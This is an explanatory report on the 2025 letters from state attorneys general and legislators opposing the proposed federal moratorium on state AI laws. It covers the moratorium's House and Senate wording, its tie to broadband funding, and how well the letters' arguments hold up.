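# State officials' 2025 letters against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

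## What would the proposed moratorium have done?

The proposed moratorium, a clause in the 2025 federal budget bill, would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their artificial intelligence (AI) laws for ten years. In May and June 2025, 40 attorneys general and 260 state legislators wrote to the United States Congress to oppose it. The House of Representatives passed the clause on 22 May, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

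State attorneys general are their states' chief legal officers and enforce the consumer protection laws that state legislators write. Both groups stood to lose powers they were using, but which powers depended on wording that Congress changed several times in seven weeks. The attorneys general wrote on 16 May, when the only text was a House committee's draft. The legislators wrote on 3 June, after the full House had passed a revised text. Both letters came before 5 June, when the Senate Commerce Committee published its first draft of the version that the Senate eventually removed.

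### State AI laws in spring 2025

Congress had passed no general law regulating AI, and states had been writing their own. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* sorted the affected laws by type. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the clause, so her account of what it would have blocked is one side's view, but her list is a fair guide to the range of the laws. A Colorado law due to take effect in February 2026 required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Utah required certain businesses to disclose that a customer was dealing with generative AI. A California law would require developers, from 2026, to publish information about their training data. Seventeen states gave consumers a right to opt out of automated profiling, usually within a broader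 privacy law. Washington, Montana and Arizona had civil remedies or penalties for deceptive deepfakes of political candidates, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act protected a person's voice against simulation. Other laws governed the state's own use of AI, as in Maryland and New York, or banned landlords from setting rents by algorithm, as in San Francisco and Philadelphia.

Counts of the affected laws vary with what they include. The consumer group Public Citizen, which opposed the moratorium, found at least 200 automation-related laws that it would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), published on 2 July. That total includes rules for autonomous vehicles and bans on deepfakes. Inside Global Tech (2025), a legal blog, referred in May to "dozens" of state AI laws enacted in 2024 and 2025 so far, a narrower count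 over a shorter period. The law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) put the number of bills pending in May at more than 1,000. Most state bills never become law, so this figure reflects legislators' interest more than the rules that companies were about to face.

Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare companies, especially small ones, from differing state rules while Congress worked out a national approach. Republican members and a US Chamber of Commerce witness made this argument at a House hearing that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covered in May. Supporters also argued that uneven state rules would put American leadership in AI at risk.

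### Preemption, and why the clause was in a budget bill

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress often preempts state law while setting a federal rule on the same subject, so that companies answer to one regulator instead of fifty. The moratorium set no such rule. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws, except those the moratorium exempted, and companies would have been subject only to the exempted laws and existing federal law. Cantwell noted in her summary that states could still have passed new AI laws, but she thought they were unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them.

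A separate bill to impose the moratorium would have been hard to pass in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate and Republicans held 53 seats. Republicans instead included it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending measures, which they were passing through budget reconciliation. Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress* describes reconciliation as a process for packages that change spending, revenues or the debt limit, which the Senate can pass without the usual three-fifths majority. Axios (2025) noted that the procedure let Republicans push through technology priorities that are normally hard to pass on their own. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill's communications provisions, including the moratorium, by 29 votes to 24 in mid-May. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Trump's 'big,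 beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*, reported that the moratorium surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments.

Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, which keeps out "extraneous" matter, including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their effect on policy. Transparency Coalition, which opposed the moratorium, explains the procedure clearly in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Any senator may object to a provision. The presiding officer then rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who interprets the chamber's rules. If the ruling goes against the provision, its supporters need 60 votes to save it. A vice president can overrule the parliamentarian, but none had done so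 in 50 years.

A ban on enforcing state laws seems a poor fit for a budget bill, and the National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body that does research for legislators in all 50 states, wrote to the House committee on 13 May that the moratorium could violate the Byrd rule (Privacy Daily, 2025). The House drafters had put the moratorium in a section that appropriated $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The Markup (2025) reported at the time that Republicans might therefore argue that limits on state regulation were essential to carrying out the spending. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, made roughly that argument when he said the limits were there "to protect the integrity of this project" (quoted by IAPP). The connection was weak, because the Commerce Department can buy software whether or not Colorado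 regulates discrimination by algorithms. But the Byrd rule applies only in the Senate, so the House could pass the clause without testing it.

### Section 43201(c) of the House bill

The moratorium took up one subsection, 43201(c), and the next subsection defined its terms. The version that the House passed would have barred states and their political subdivisions, such as cities and counties, from enforcing any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". The ban would have lasted ten years from the date of enactment.

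Much of the clause's reach came from its definitions. It used the definition of "artificial intelligence" in a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. It defined an AI model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. The term "AI system" covered hardware, data systems, tools and utilities that ran at least partly on AI, so a large product with one AI component would have counted.

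The term "automated decision system" was broader still. It covered any computation that drew on machine learning, statistical models, data analysis or AI and produced a simple result, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Any one of these sources was enough, so a process could qualify without containing any AI. An ordinary statistical formula for credit scores seems to fit the definition, as does a program that ranks job applicants. Goodwin's lawyers expected the definition to affect oversight of finance, insurance, education and health care.

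The drafters then listed what the ban would not touch. A state could go on enforcing a law that met all of these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or ease its deployment, or else to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement in a way that helps adoption.
- It placed no substantive requirement on AI, whether about design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax or anything else. There were two exemptions here: requirements that federal law imposes, and requirements in a generally applicable law that treats AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions.
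- It imposed no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

Separately, a state could enforce any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty.

The drafters joined the three conditions in the list with "and", so on a literal reading a law would have had to meet all three to be protected. A law of general applicability, such as a ban on fraud, applies to AI and everything else alike. It would easily meet the conditions on requirements and fees, but it would fail the condition about purpose, because its primary purpose is not to help AI. The allowance for generally applicable laws would then have protected almost nothing.

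The clause's defenders understood it differently. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft it, said that states could go on enforcing traditional consumer protection laws, as Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) reported on 21 May. One could plausibly reach his conclusion without relying on the exceptions, because a general fraud law may not be a law "regulating" AI. A 6 June report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also summarized the exceptions as if each applied independently (ARI (2025)). The Institute for Law & AI later acknowledged the debate over the exact scope but thought that the House version would have blocked virtually any state or local rule regulating AI. The moratorium never became law, so no court had to choose between these readings.

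### What changed between the committee and the House floor

The attorneys general were responding to a harsher version of the moratorium than the one the House passed six days after their letter. The earlier version, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) of 11 May, had no exception for criminal penalties. House leaders added the exception later, and it appears as new text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print*, a computer-generated comparison of the earlier bill with the version prepared for the floor.

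A spokesperson for the committee told IAPP that the revisions followed talks with consumer protection groups. The aim was to address the enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material and keep criminal penalties for abuses of AI at full strength. Cantwell's summary accepted that the new exception would save criminal laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, but victims would still have lost the right to sue under state deepfake laws.

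The comparison shows other edits:

- The committee's draft had simply covered laws "regulating" AI. The words "limiting, restricting" and "entered into interstate commerce" were both new. The commerce phrase ties the ban to Congress's constitutional power over trade between states, though it probably excluded little, since most commercial software crosses state lines.
- In the committee's draft, easing the deployment of AI and streamlining procedures were separate conditions, also joined by "and". A state law written to help AI would, read literally, have had to do both. The House text made them alternatives.
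- The words "software" and "application" dropped out of the definition of an AI system. "Tool" and "utility" stayed, so the practical effect is hard to see.

None of these edits changed the ten-year term or the "and" that put general laws in doubt. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the whole moratorium before the vote, but the House Rules Committee rejected this. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The Washington Examiner's report on the bill's passage, *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, still quoted the older committee draft as the bill's text.

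### The Senate's version and the broadband money

In the Senate, where the Byrd rule does apply, the clause needed a firmer link to the budget. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Ted Cruz, released a version that replaced the outright ban with a condition on federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet access. Roll Call (2025) reported that the new text would add $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and make eligibility depend on a state pausing its AI regulations. The pause would again last ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation found the two versions otherwise largely similar, though the Senate committee had left out the exception for criminal penalties.

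A state that turned down the money could keep enforcing its laws, so strictly speaking this was no longer preemption. How free that choice was depended on how much money the state would give up, and senators never agreed on the amount.

On Cruz's reading, only the new $500 million was at stake. His opponents pointed to a different provision, which Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) explained would let the federal agency running BEAD "deobligate" the grants of a state that did not comply with the moratorium, meaning take back money it had already committed. The government had by then committed all $42.45 billion of the original program to the states. As a rough illustration, an even split among fifty states would give each $10 million of the $500 million and about $850 million of the $42.45 billion. A state that valued its AI laws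 might well give up $10 million, but very few could give up $850 million. For states that could not, the condition would have worked much like the House's ban.

The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, decided on 21 June that the conditional version could stay in the bill under the Byrd rule, so it could pass with a simple majority. The following week she reportedly asked Cruz to reword it to make clear that it did not affect the $42.45 billion. Cruz revised the text, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described the $500 million as "optional". Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported on 25 June that he now called the moratorium "voluntary" and a "temporary pause". But Cantwell said in a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2025) that his new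 language still held $42 billion in broadband funding "hostage".

Cantwell and Cruz were still arguing on 30 June, while the Senate worked through amendments to the budget bill. Cantwell said the latest wording could still put the whole $42.45 billion at risk, and Cruz denied it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) described the final form in terms closer to Cruz's, as a condition on states that wanted a share of the extra $500 million. Cruz voted to remove the provision the next morning.

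## Who signed the letters, and what did they say?

The attorneys general addressed their letter of 16 May to the four party leaders of Congress: Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, and the two minority leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. They sent it through the National Association of Attorneys General, and the law firm Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* treats it as an official policy letter of that association. A group of advocacy organizations individually recruited the legislators who wrote on 3 June, who had no comparable association backing them.

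### The attorneys general's letter

Four attorneys general led the letter: Democrats Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, and Republicans John Formella of New Hampshire and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee. Colorado and Tennessee had two of the best-known laws at stake, Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems and Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

News reports differ on how many people signed. A press release from the Washington State Attorney General's Office lists all 40 jurisdictions: 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Reports that give 37 are presumably counting only the states. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) gave 49, which is wrong.

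Fifteen of the 40 attorneys general were Republicans, from Arkansas, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Virginia. Another 23 were Democrats, and the two from territories are harder to classify by party.

The attorneys general of Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Kentucky, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Texas, West Virginia and Wyoming did not sign. All 13 were Republicans, so every Democratic state attorney general signed, while Republicans split, with 15 signing and 13 not. The letter can fairly be called bipartisan, but it does not show a settled view among Republican attorneys general.

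A missing signature does not show support for the moratorium either. Texas is the largest state that did not sign the letter, and its legislature passed its own framework for public and private uses of AI in 2025, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

The attorneys general began with what the moratorium would undo. They called its likely effect on reasonable state efforts "sweeping and wholly destructive", and said it would reach hundreds of existing and pending laws from legislatures under both parties. They named these kinds of law:

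- Protection against AI-generated explicit material. California, for example, had outlawed child sexual abuse material made with generative AI in 2024.
- Bans on deepfakes that mislead voters or consumers, as in Washington.
- Protection for renters where landlords use algorithms to set rents, as in San Francisco.
- Limits on spam calls and texts. Several states restrict automated dialing systems, which select and call numbers without a person.
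- Basic disclosures when a consumer is dealing with certain kinds of AI, as in Utah.
- Protection of a person's identity in endorsements and other AI-generated content, as in the ELVIS Act.

Most of these laws are ordinary consumer protection, and even readers with no interest in AI policy would probably recognize the harms. The attorneys general were pointing out how much the phrase "automated decision systems" might cover. The spam laws are perhaps the clearest example, because few people think of them as AI regulation.

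The attorneys general's main objection was that the bill contained no regulatory scheme to replace or supplement the state laws, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI", as quoted by StateScoop. "Entirely" is too strong, since existing federal law would still have applied. They also called it "irresponsible" to broadly ban state action while Congress was failing to act.

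The officials cited Congress's record on privacy and social media as evidence that it would keep failing to act. They wrote that for years they had watched technology companies introduce harmful products while the federal response fell far short, and that states had stepped in. They expected the same to happen with AI. According to StateScoop's summary, the lack of federal action had made state legislatures the default place to address AI's risks, with state attorneys general doing most of the enforcement.

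The attorneys general could still support a federal AI law. They said they would welcome a partnership with Congress and referred to recommendations they had made in 2023. In comments to a federal agency that year, attorneys general had asked that any federal system for regulating AI give them concurrent enforcement authority, meaning the power to enforce the federal rules alongside the federal government. This arrangement is familiar in consumer law; the federal statute on children's online privacy, for example, lets state attorneys general bring cases under it. It would let the attorneys general remain enforcers even if they lost some state laws, whereas the moratorium would have taken away both those laws and their enforcement role.

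The attorneys general also acknowledged that some national security questions about AI are uniquely federal, and they wanted the United States to keep its lead in the technology. Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on American leadership as an argument. The attorneys general accepted that goal but disputed that it required a halt to state enforcement.

Individual signers were blunter. Rob Bonta, the Democratic attorney general of California, where OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic are based, said he strongly opposed any effort to stop states from developing and enforcing "common-sense regulation" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

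### The legislators' letter

Brandon Guffey, a Republican in the South Carolina House of Representatives, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader in the South Dakota Senate, led the second letter. In all, 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent signed it, according to MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, a release from Americans for Responsible Innovation. They came from all 50 states, including the 13 whose attorneys general had not signed the May letter.

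Guffey was a useful person to have at the top because it was difficult to present him as an opponent of the administration or of technology. He chaired a South Carolina panel on AI regulation, and President Trump had praised him the month before for his work on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without the subject's consent. "The last thing I want to do is stifle innovation," he told the Washington Post on the day of the letter. He also asked whether it was constitutional to remove states' rights to protect their own citizens.

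*Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, published the day the letter was released, lists five advocacy groups as its organizers: the Transparency Coalition, Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Pluribus News credited Americans for Responsible Innovation with the coordination. All five groups wanted more regulation of AI or of children's media, so the letter was partly the product of a campaign. Its 260 signers were roughly 3.5% of the country's approximately 7,400 state legislators. They were split almost evenly between the parties, which suggests that the organizers sought a balance, though no published account reports this. The letter is still good evidence that opposition to the moratorium existed in both parties and every state, but it is much weaker evidence of how common that opposition was.

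By contrast, the attorneys general's letter carried the signatures of 37 of the 50 people who hold that office in the states.

The legislators opened with "strong opposition" to the provision and repeated some of the attorneys general's case. They pointed to "the long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms" and objected that the moratorium would halt laws already in force. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10-Year Freeze on AI Laws* (2025) printed their list of these laws, which covers consumer transparency, government purchases of new technology, patient protection, and the defense of artists and creators. The list is more general than the attorneys general's, but it adds health care and the state's own use of AI. The legislators also said the moratorium would affect "more than just AI development", a milder form of the attorneys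 general's concern about its reach.

In the rest of the letter, the signers wrote that they regularly heard from constituents about online harms and the effects of AI on their communities. They mentioned young people facing new threats online, older people whom scammers target with AI, and workers and creators in a changing economy. They called states and localities "more nimble in their response than Congress and federal agencies", as quoted in StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*.

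The signers also argued that because AI was changing quickly, states should serve as "laboratories of democracy". If fifty legislatures try different rules, Congress can later copy what works and avoid what does not. They wrote that a ten-year halt would "freeze policy innovation" when nobody yet knew the best way to govern AI, and would cut short the democratic discussion going on in the states. This argument concerns future laws, so it could hold even if every AI law already passed were badly drafted.

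The legislators described the moratorium less precisely than the attorneys general had. They wrote that it would bar state and local AI laws "until Congress acts", but the ban would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress acted. The mistake arguably made the clause sound more reasonable than it was.

They closed by urging Congress to reject any provision in that year's reconciliation package that preempted state and local AI legislation. This would cover both the clause the House had passed and a rewritten one, such as the version the Senate committee published two days later. Like the attorneys general, they limited themselves to the bill at hand and did not rule out a federal law. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said more explicitly in the group's own release that there was room to debate preempting a targeted set of state laws alongside a federal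 framework, but that this proposal was too broad and offered nothing federal in return.

### What enforcers and lawmakers stressed

Both groups complained of federal inaction and used social media as the example. Otherwise, each tended to defend its own job. The attorneys general wrote about specific harms, existing legal protections and their duty to enforce them. The legislators wrote more about flexibility, experimentation and the problems of the next decade. A shorter moratorium would have addressed much of the legislators' concern about the future, while an exemption for existing laws would have addressed much of the attorneys general's concern about the present. Either change alone would probably not have addressed both concerns.

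The letters also differ in how easy they are to check. Anyone can look up whether a state has a law on rent-setting algorithms and ask whether the moratorium would have blocked it, but testing whether state experiments would have produced good AI policy by 2035 is much harder.

Neither group said much about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or that escape human control. The attorneys general came closest when they mentioned national security, which they treated as a matter for the federal government. In the excerpts of the legislators' letter that the organizers and the press published, the dangers they named were scams, online threats to young people, and disruption for workers. The legislators also wrote that AI would raise "some of the most important public policy questions of our time", a phrase broad enough to include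 catastrophic risk.

The letters' emphasis on harms such as deepfakes and phone scams, rather than catastrophic risk, is slightly surprising because Americans for Responsible Innovation organized the second letter. Pluribus News describes the group as concerned with AI's harms, emerging risks and effects on national security. One likely reason for the emphasis is that the organizers needed hundreds of signers, and any state legislator can explain a deepfake or a phone scam to voters. Another is that states had few laws about catastrophic risk in 2025, so a moratorium on enforcement would have had little effect in that area. State attorneys general later shifted their emphasis. In September 2026, a group of them from 23 states warned Congress about national security and infrastructure, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

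### Other letters from state officials

Several smaller groups also wrote in May and June. In New York, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Democratic colleagues from both chambers of the state legislature wrote to Speaker Johnson on 15 May and copied seven of the state's Republican members of Congress (Gonzalez, 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium*). Her press release, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and 50+ New York State Legislators Sign Letter* (2025), gives 55 signers, but the posted letter has 56 different names and lists one senator twice.

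The New York signers made two points that the larger letters left out or barely touched. New York had passed a law on how its own agencies use automated decision tools, and they objected that Congress would stop a state from regulating its own government. They also pointed out that the moratorium exempted state laws that removed obstacles to AI while blocking laws that imposed limits. As evidence of harm, they cited a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot, and a 2023 lawsuit over UnitedHealthcare's use of an algorithm to deny claims.

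Thirty-five members of the California Legislature (2025), three of them Republicans, wrote to Johnson and Jeffries on 20 May. Their letter relied on legal argument more than the others did. They argued that the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. They cited *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept states from authorizing sports betting. The legislators reasoned that Congress may displace state rules by regulating companies directly, but may not order state legislatures not to legislate. They thought the moratorium did the latter because it gave AI companies no federal rules to follow.

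The Californians were also unusually willing to make concessions. They accepted that a "patchwork" of differing state rules was undesirable, and they supported targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI systems. Their examples of harm were deepfake child sexual abuse material, fake nude images of eighth-grade students, and chatbots that pose as medical professionals or form sexual relationships with children. One signer, state senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. The letter's examples did not include such risks.

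On the same day, seven leaders of two Vermont House committees wrote to their state's congressional delegation to express "strong opposition" (James, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). The delegation consisted of Senators Bernie Sanders and Peter Welch and Representative Becca Balint, none of whom was likely to vote for the budget bill anyway. Legislators from seven states also wrote an open letter with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues) listed risks including deepfakes, misinformation, job displacement and the exploitation of vulnerable workers and consumers.

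The associations that represent state governments in Washington also opposed the moratorium. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) wrote to the House committee on 13 May, before the attorneys general did. In its announcement the next day, NCSL (2025) argued that legislators needed flexibility because the implications of AI for privacy, fraud, work, education and public safety were still changing. It also reported that at least 45 states and Puerto Rico had introduced about 550 AI bills that session. Tabin (2025), in *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, told a Vermont committee that NCSL based its opposition on a resolution its members had approved unanimously the previous August. This existing policy helps to explain how NCSL could respond so fast.

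When NCSL next wrote, to the Senate in late June, the moratorium had become a condition on broadband money. NCSL (2025) objected to both the condition and the moratorium itself. NCSL's president, Wayne Harper, the Republican president pro tempore of the Utah Senate, signed the letter with legislators from both parties. Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision* quoted their request that senators work with state leaders "without coercion or federal overreach". They also warned that the provision could disrupt infrastructure investment. The May letters did not make this argument because the House version did not affect broadband funds.

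Associations of administrators also wrote to Congress. NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, warned Congress on 16 May that the moratorium was not a budget measure and would hamper state policy for a decade. In June, NASCIO (2025), which represents the states' chief information officers, joined other associations in a letter to the Senate on behalf of the 50 states, 3,069 counties and 19,000 cities. These organizations, whose members buy and run AI systems, said they were enthusiastic about using AI in traffic systems, permitting and public safety, but they opposed both the moratorium and any condition on federal funds.

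The attorneys general's last letter before the vote dealt with privacy. On 23 June the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) and the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont wrote to Thune and Schumer. All six attorneys general were Democrats and had signed the May letter. More than a dozen states already gave consumers the right to opt out of automated processing of their personal data where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The signatories mainly feared that under the moratorium this right would remain in law but be unenforceable. They rejected both outright preemption and the broadband condition.

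They also answered the patchwork argument directly, which the attorneys general had not done in May. They called the concern overstated because states copy one another's laws. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring notice of data breaches, and every state now has a similar one. Nearly 20 states had followed California's 2018 consumer privacy law with comprehensive laws of their own, which the signers described as "remarkably consistent". Regulators from seven states had also recently formed a consortium to coordinate their work. The signers added that federal privacy statutes on health and financial records already let states set stricter rules, and that California's economy had grown despite its stricter rules.

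## Do the letters' arguments hold up?

State officials mainly argued that the moratorium would wipe out existing protections, leave Americans "entirely unprotected" and infringe states' rights, and that states respond to new technology faster than Congress does and show it what works. The claim about existing protections holds up best. The constitutional claim about states' rights is probably the weakest, at least against the House version.

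### Four laws and the exceptions

The House text joined its exceptions with "and", so it would have exempted little besides criminal bans if read literally. Supporters read the exceptions as alternatives. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), an explainer from the free-market R Street Institute, treated the exception for general laws as "crucial" and sufficient by itself. Cruz's office moved the text toward that reading on 25 June by adding "or" between two exception clauses, according to an update to *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues* (Brody, 2025).

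The table applies the supporters' more generous reading to four kinds of law that the attorneys general wanted to protect. In the Senate column, "blocked" means a state could not enforce the law and still meet the moratorium's funding condition.

| State law | House version | Senate draft of 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose a chatbot | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ban on rent-setting algorithms | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
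| Criminal ban on AI-made sexual images | Survives | Disputed |
| Right to opt out of automated decisions | Disputed | Disputed |

The disclosure duty is the easiest case. Utah's law places a requirement on businesses because they use generative AI, so it is not a general law. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), the June white paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated it "likely" to fall. Utah could still sue a company whose chatbot deceived customers, as supporters of the moratorium could point out, but it would have to show deception. Under the disclosure law, the state has to show only that the company failed to disclose its use of AI.

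A program that recommends rents to landlords closely fits the definition of an automated decision system, and Cantwell listed the city bans among the laws that the moratorium would block. Even a city ban that covered all rent-setting software, with or without AI, would probably not have qualified for the House text's exception for general laws. That exception required equal treatment of comparable systems that were neither AI nor automated decision systems, and software that recommends a rent is almost always an automated decision system. Ordinary antitrust law would still have applied to landlords who used software to fix prices.

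Whether the argument about AI-made sexual images holds up depends on when a letter was written, because only the text that the House passed had an exception for criminal penalties. The attorneys general wrote before the House added it, so their warning was fair. The Transparency Coalition's page *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (TCAI, 2025) reprints the Senate committee's June draft. Under that draft, prosecutors would have had to argue that their statute was a "generally applicable law". That argument is plausible for a ban on child sexual abuse material however someone makes it, but much harder to make for a statute that singles out AI.

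Even the House exception covered only the criminal part of a law. Haykel cites a 2025 Virginia statute that makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud or defamation and also lets the person depicted sue. The House version would have kept the criminal provision but might have voided the right to sue.

The privacy opt-out is the hardest case to judge. Haykel examined the opt-out in a 2023 Texas law, which covers "solely automated processing", and thought it only "possible" that the moratorium would void it. A court might have limited the moratorium to laws mainly about AI, though he considered that a strained reading of the text. IAPP expected states to lose their rules on automated decisions but keep the rest of their privacy laws, if courts could separate the two. Frazier and Thierer stressed that broad privacy laws would stand, but accepted that provisions aimed at AI might not.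 It seems more likely than not that the moratorium would have voided the opt-out, because the decisions the opt-out covers very nearly match the moratorium's definition.

Frazier and Thierer advised states to avoid the ban by writing technology-neutral laws. For example, a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, so a state that followed this advice might have written another law it could not enforce. The moratorium's wording did not follow its supporters' distinction between AI-specific and general laws, though the distinction itself was reasonable.

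The legislators were also right that more was at stake than AI development. Haykel thought the moratorium might reach laws in New York, Connecticut and Utah that limit social media features for minors, because recommendation algorithms fall within its definitions. He was less worried about laws on a state's own use of AI, such as those in California and New Hampshire, because they seemed to him unrelated to interstate commerce. Cantwell disagreed in cases where a state buys commercial AI products. So New York legislators may have been only partly right when they complained that Congress would stop the state from regulating its own government.

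### Would people have been "entirely unprotected"?

Many laws that apply to AI do not mention it. Frazier and Thierer pointed to civil rights laws, statutes against unfair and deceptive practices, product recalls, liability for defective products, and common law suits. Federal agencies would also have kept their powers. Frazier and Thierer quoted a 2024 advisory from the Massachusetts attorney general, which told companies that existing state consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would in any other context. The Massachusetts attorney general signed the May letter a year later.

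Kelley Drye also did not think the drafters meant to affect neutral consumer protection laws, and it expected attorneys general to keep using them against AI companies.

Some opponents replied that these laws would not have survived either. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an undated memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, worked from the House committee's draft and concluded that the exceptions saved "nothing". It argued that if almost all software counts as AI or as an automated decision system, the test about comparable systems has nothing left to compare it with. Brody (2025), in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, similarly warned that the clause could undo most state laws.

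The drafting problem was real, but the memo greatly exaggerates it. One of its examples is a self-driving car that goes through a school zone at 90 miles an hour, immune from speeding laws. A judge seems unlikely to decide that a speed limit is a law "regulating artificial intelligence". Judges also sometimes presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes this clear, although Frazier and Thierer acknowledge a debate over whether that presumption applies to an express ban. The Senate's June draft dropped the test about comparable systems and gave "a body of common law" as an example of what it would preserve.

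A better argument for the attorneys general is that general laws often can't replace AI-specific ones, because they mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and the victim or the state has to find out what happened. Illinois passed a law in 2024 that bars employers from using AI in ways that cause discrimination and requires them to tell employees when they use it in employment decisions. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely void the law. Discrimination would have remained illegal under older civil rights law, but a worker who doesn't know that a program scored her application is unlikely to sue over the score.

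Uncertainty about which laws the moratorium covered would also have weakened the laws it left in place. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in the moratorium. Tennessee's ELVIS Act forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, which sounds general, yet the legislature plainly passed it because of AI. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, also thought that companies could probably have sued to block enforcement of a covered state law themselves. An attorney general with a small technology staff might have avoided cases where it was unclear whether the ban applied.

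The accurate description was therefore "less protected" rather than "entirely unprotected." The attorneys general had a stronger objection, that Congress offered nothing to replace the state laws it would block. Supporters answered that Congress had done this before. Frazier and Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet and created no federal tax in their place. Goodman (2025), a law professor at Rutgers, replied in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* that the 1998 law initially lasted three years and covered one well-defined kind of rule. The AI clause, she noted, would last ten years and affect insurance, criminal sentencing and school choice. The precedent shows that a moratorium without a federal replacement is possible, but it is weak support for one this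 broad.

### State experiments and the patchwork

Supporters' most persuasive argument concerned the effect of fifty sets of rules on companies that sell the same product everywhere. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025). Cruz was planning a federal "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out products under lighter rules, and he wanted it to prevent states from overregulating (Kiowa County Press). Obernolte said that a freeze on state AI laws would let more self-driving cars onto roads across the country (Bloomberg Government, *Self-Driving Cars Seen Benefiting From AI Rule Pause in Tax Bill*, 2025). His example suits the argument well because cars cross state lines and manufacturers cannot easily change a car's design to suit each state it enters.

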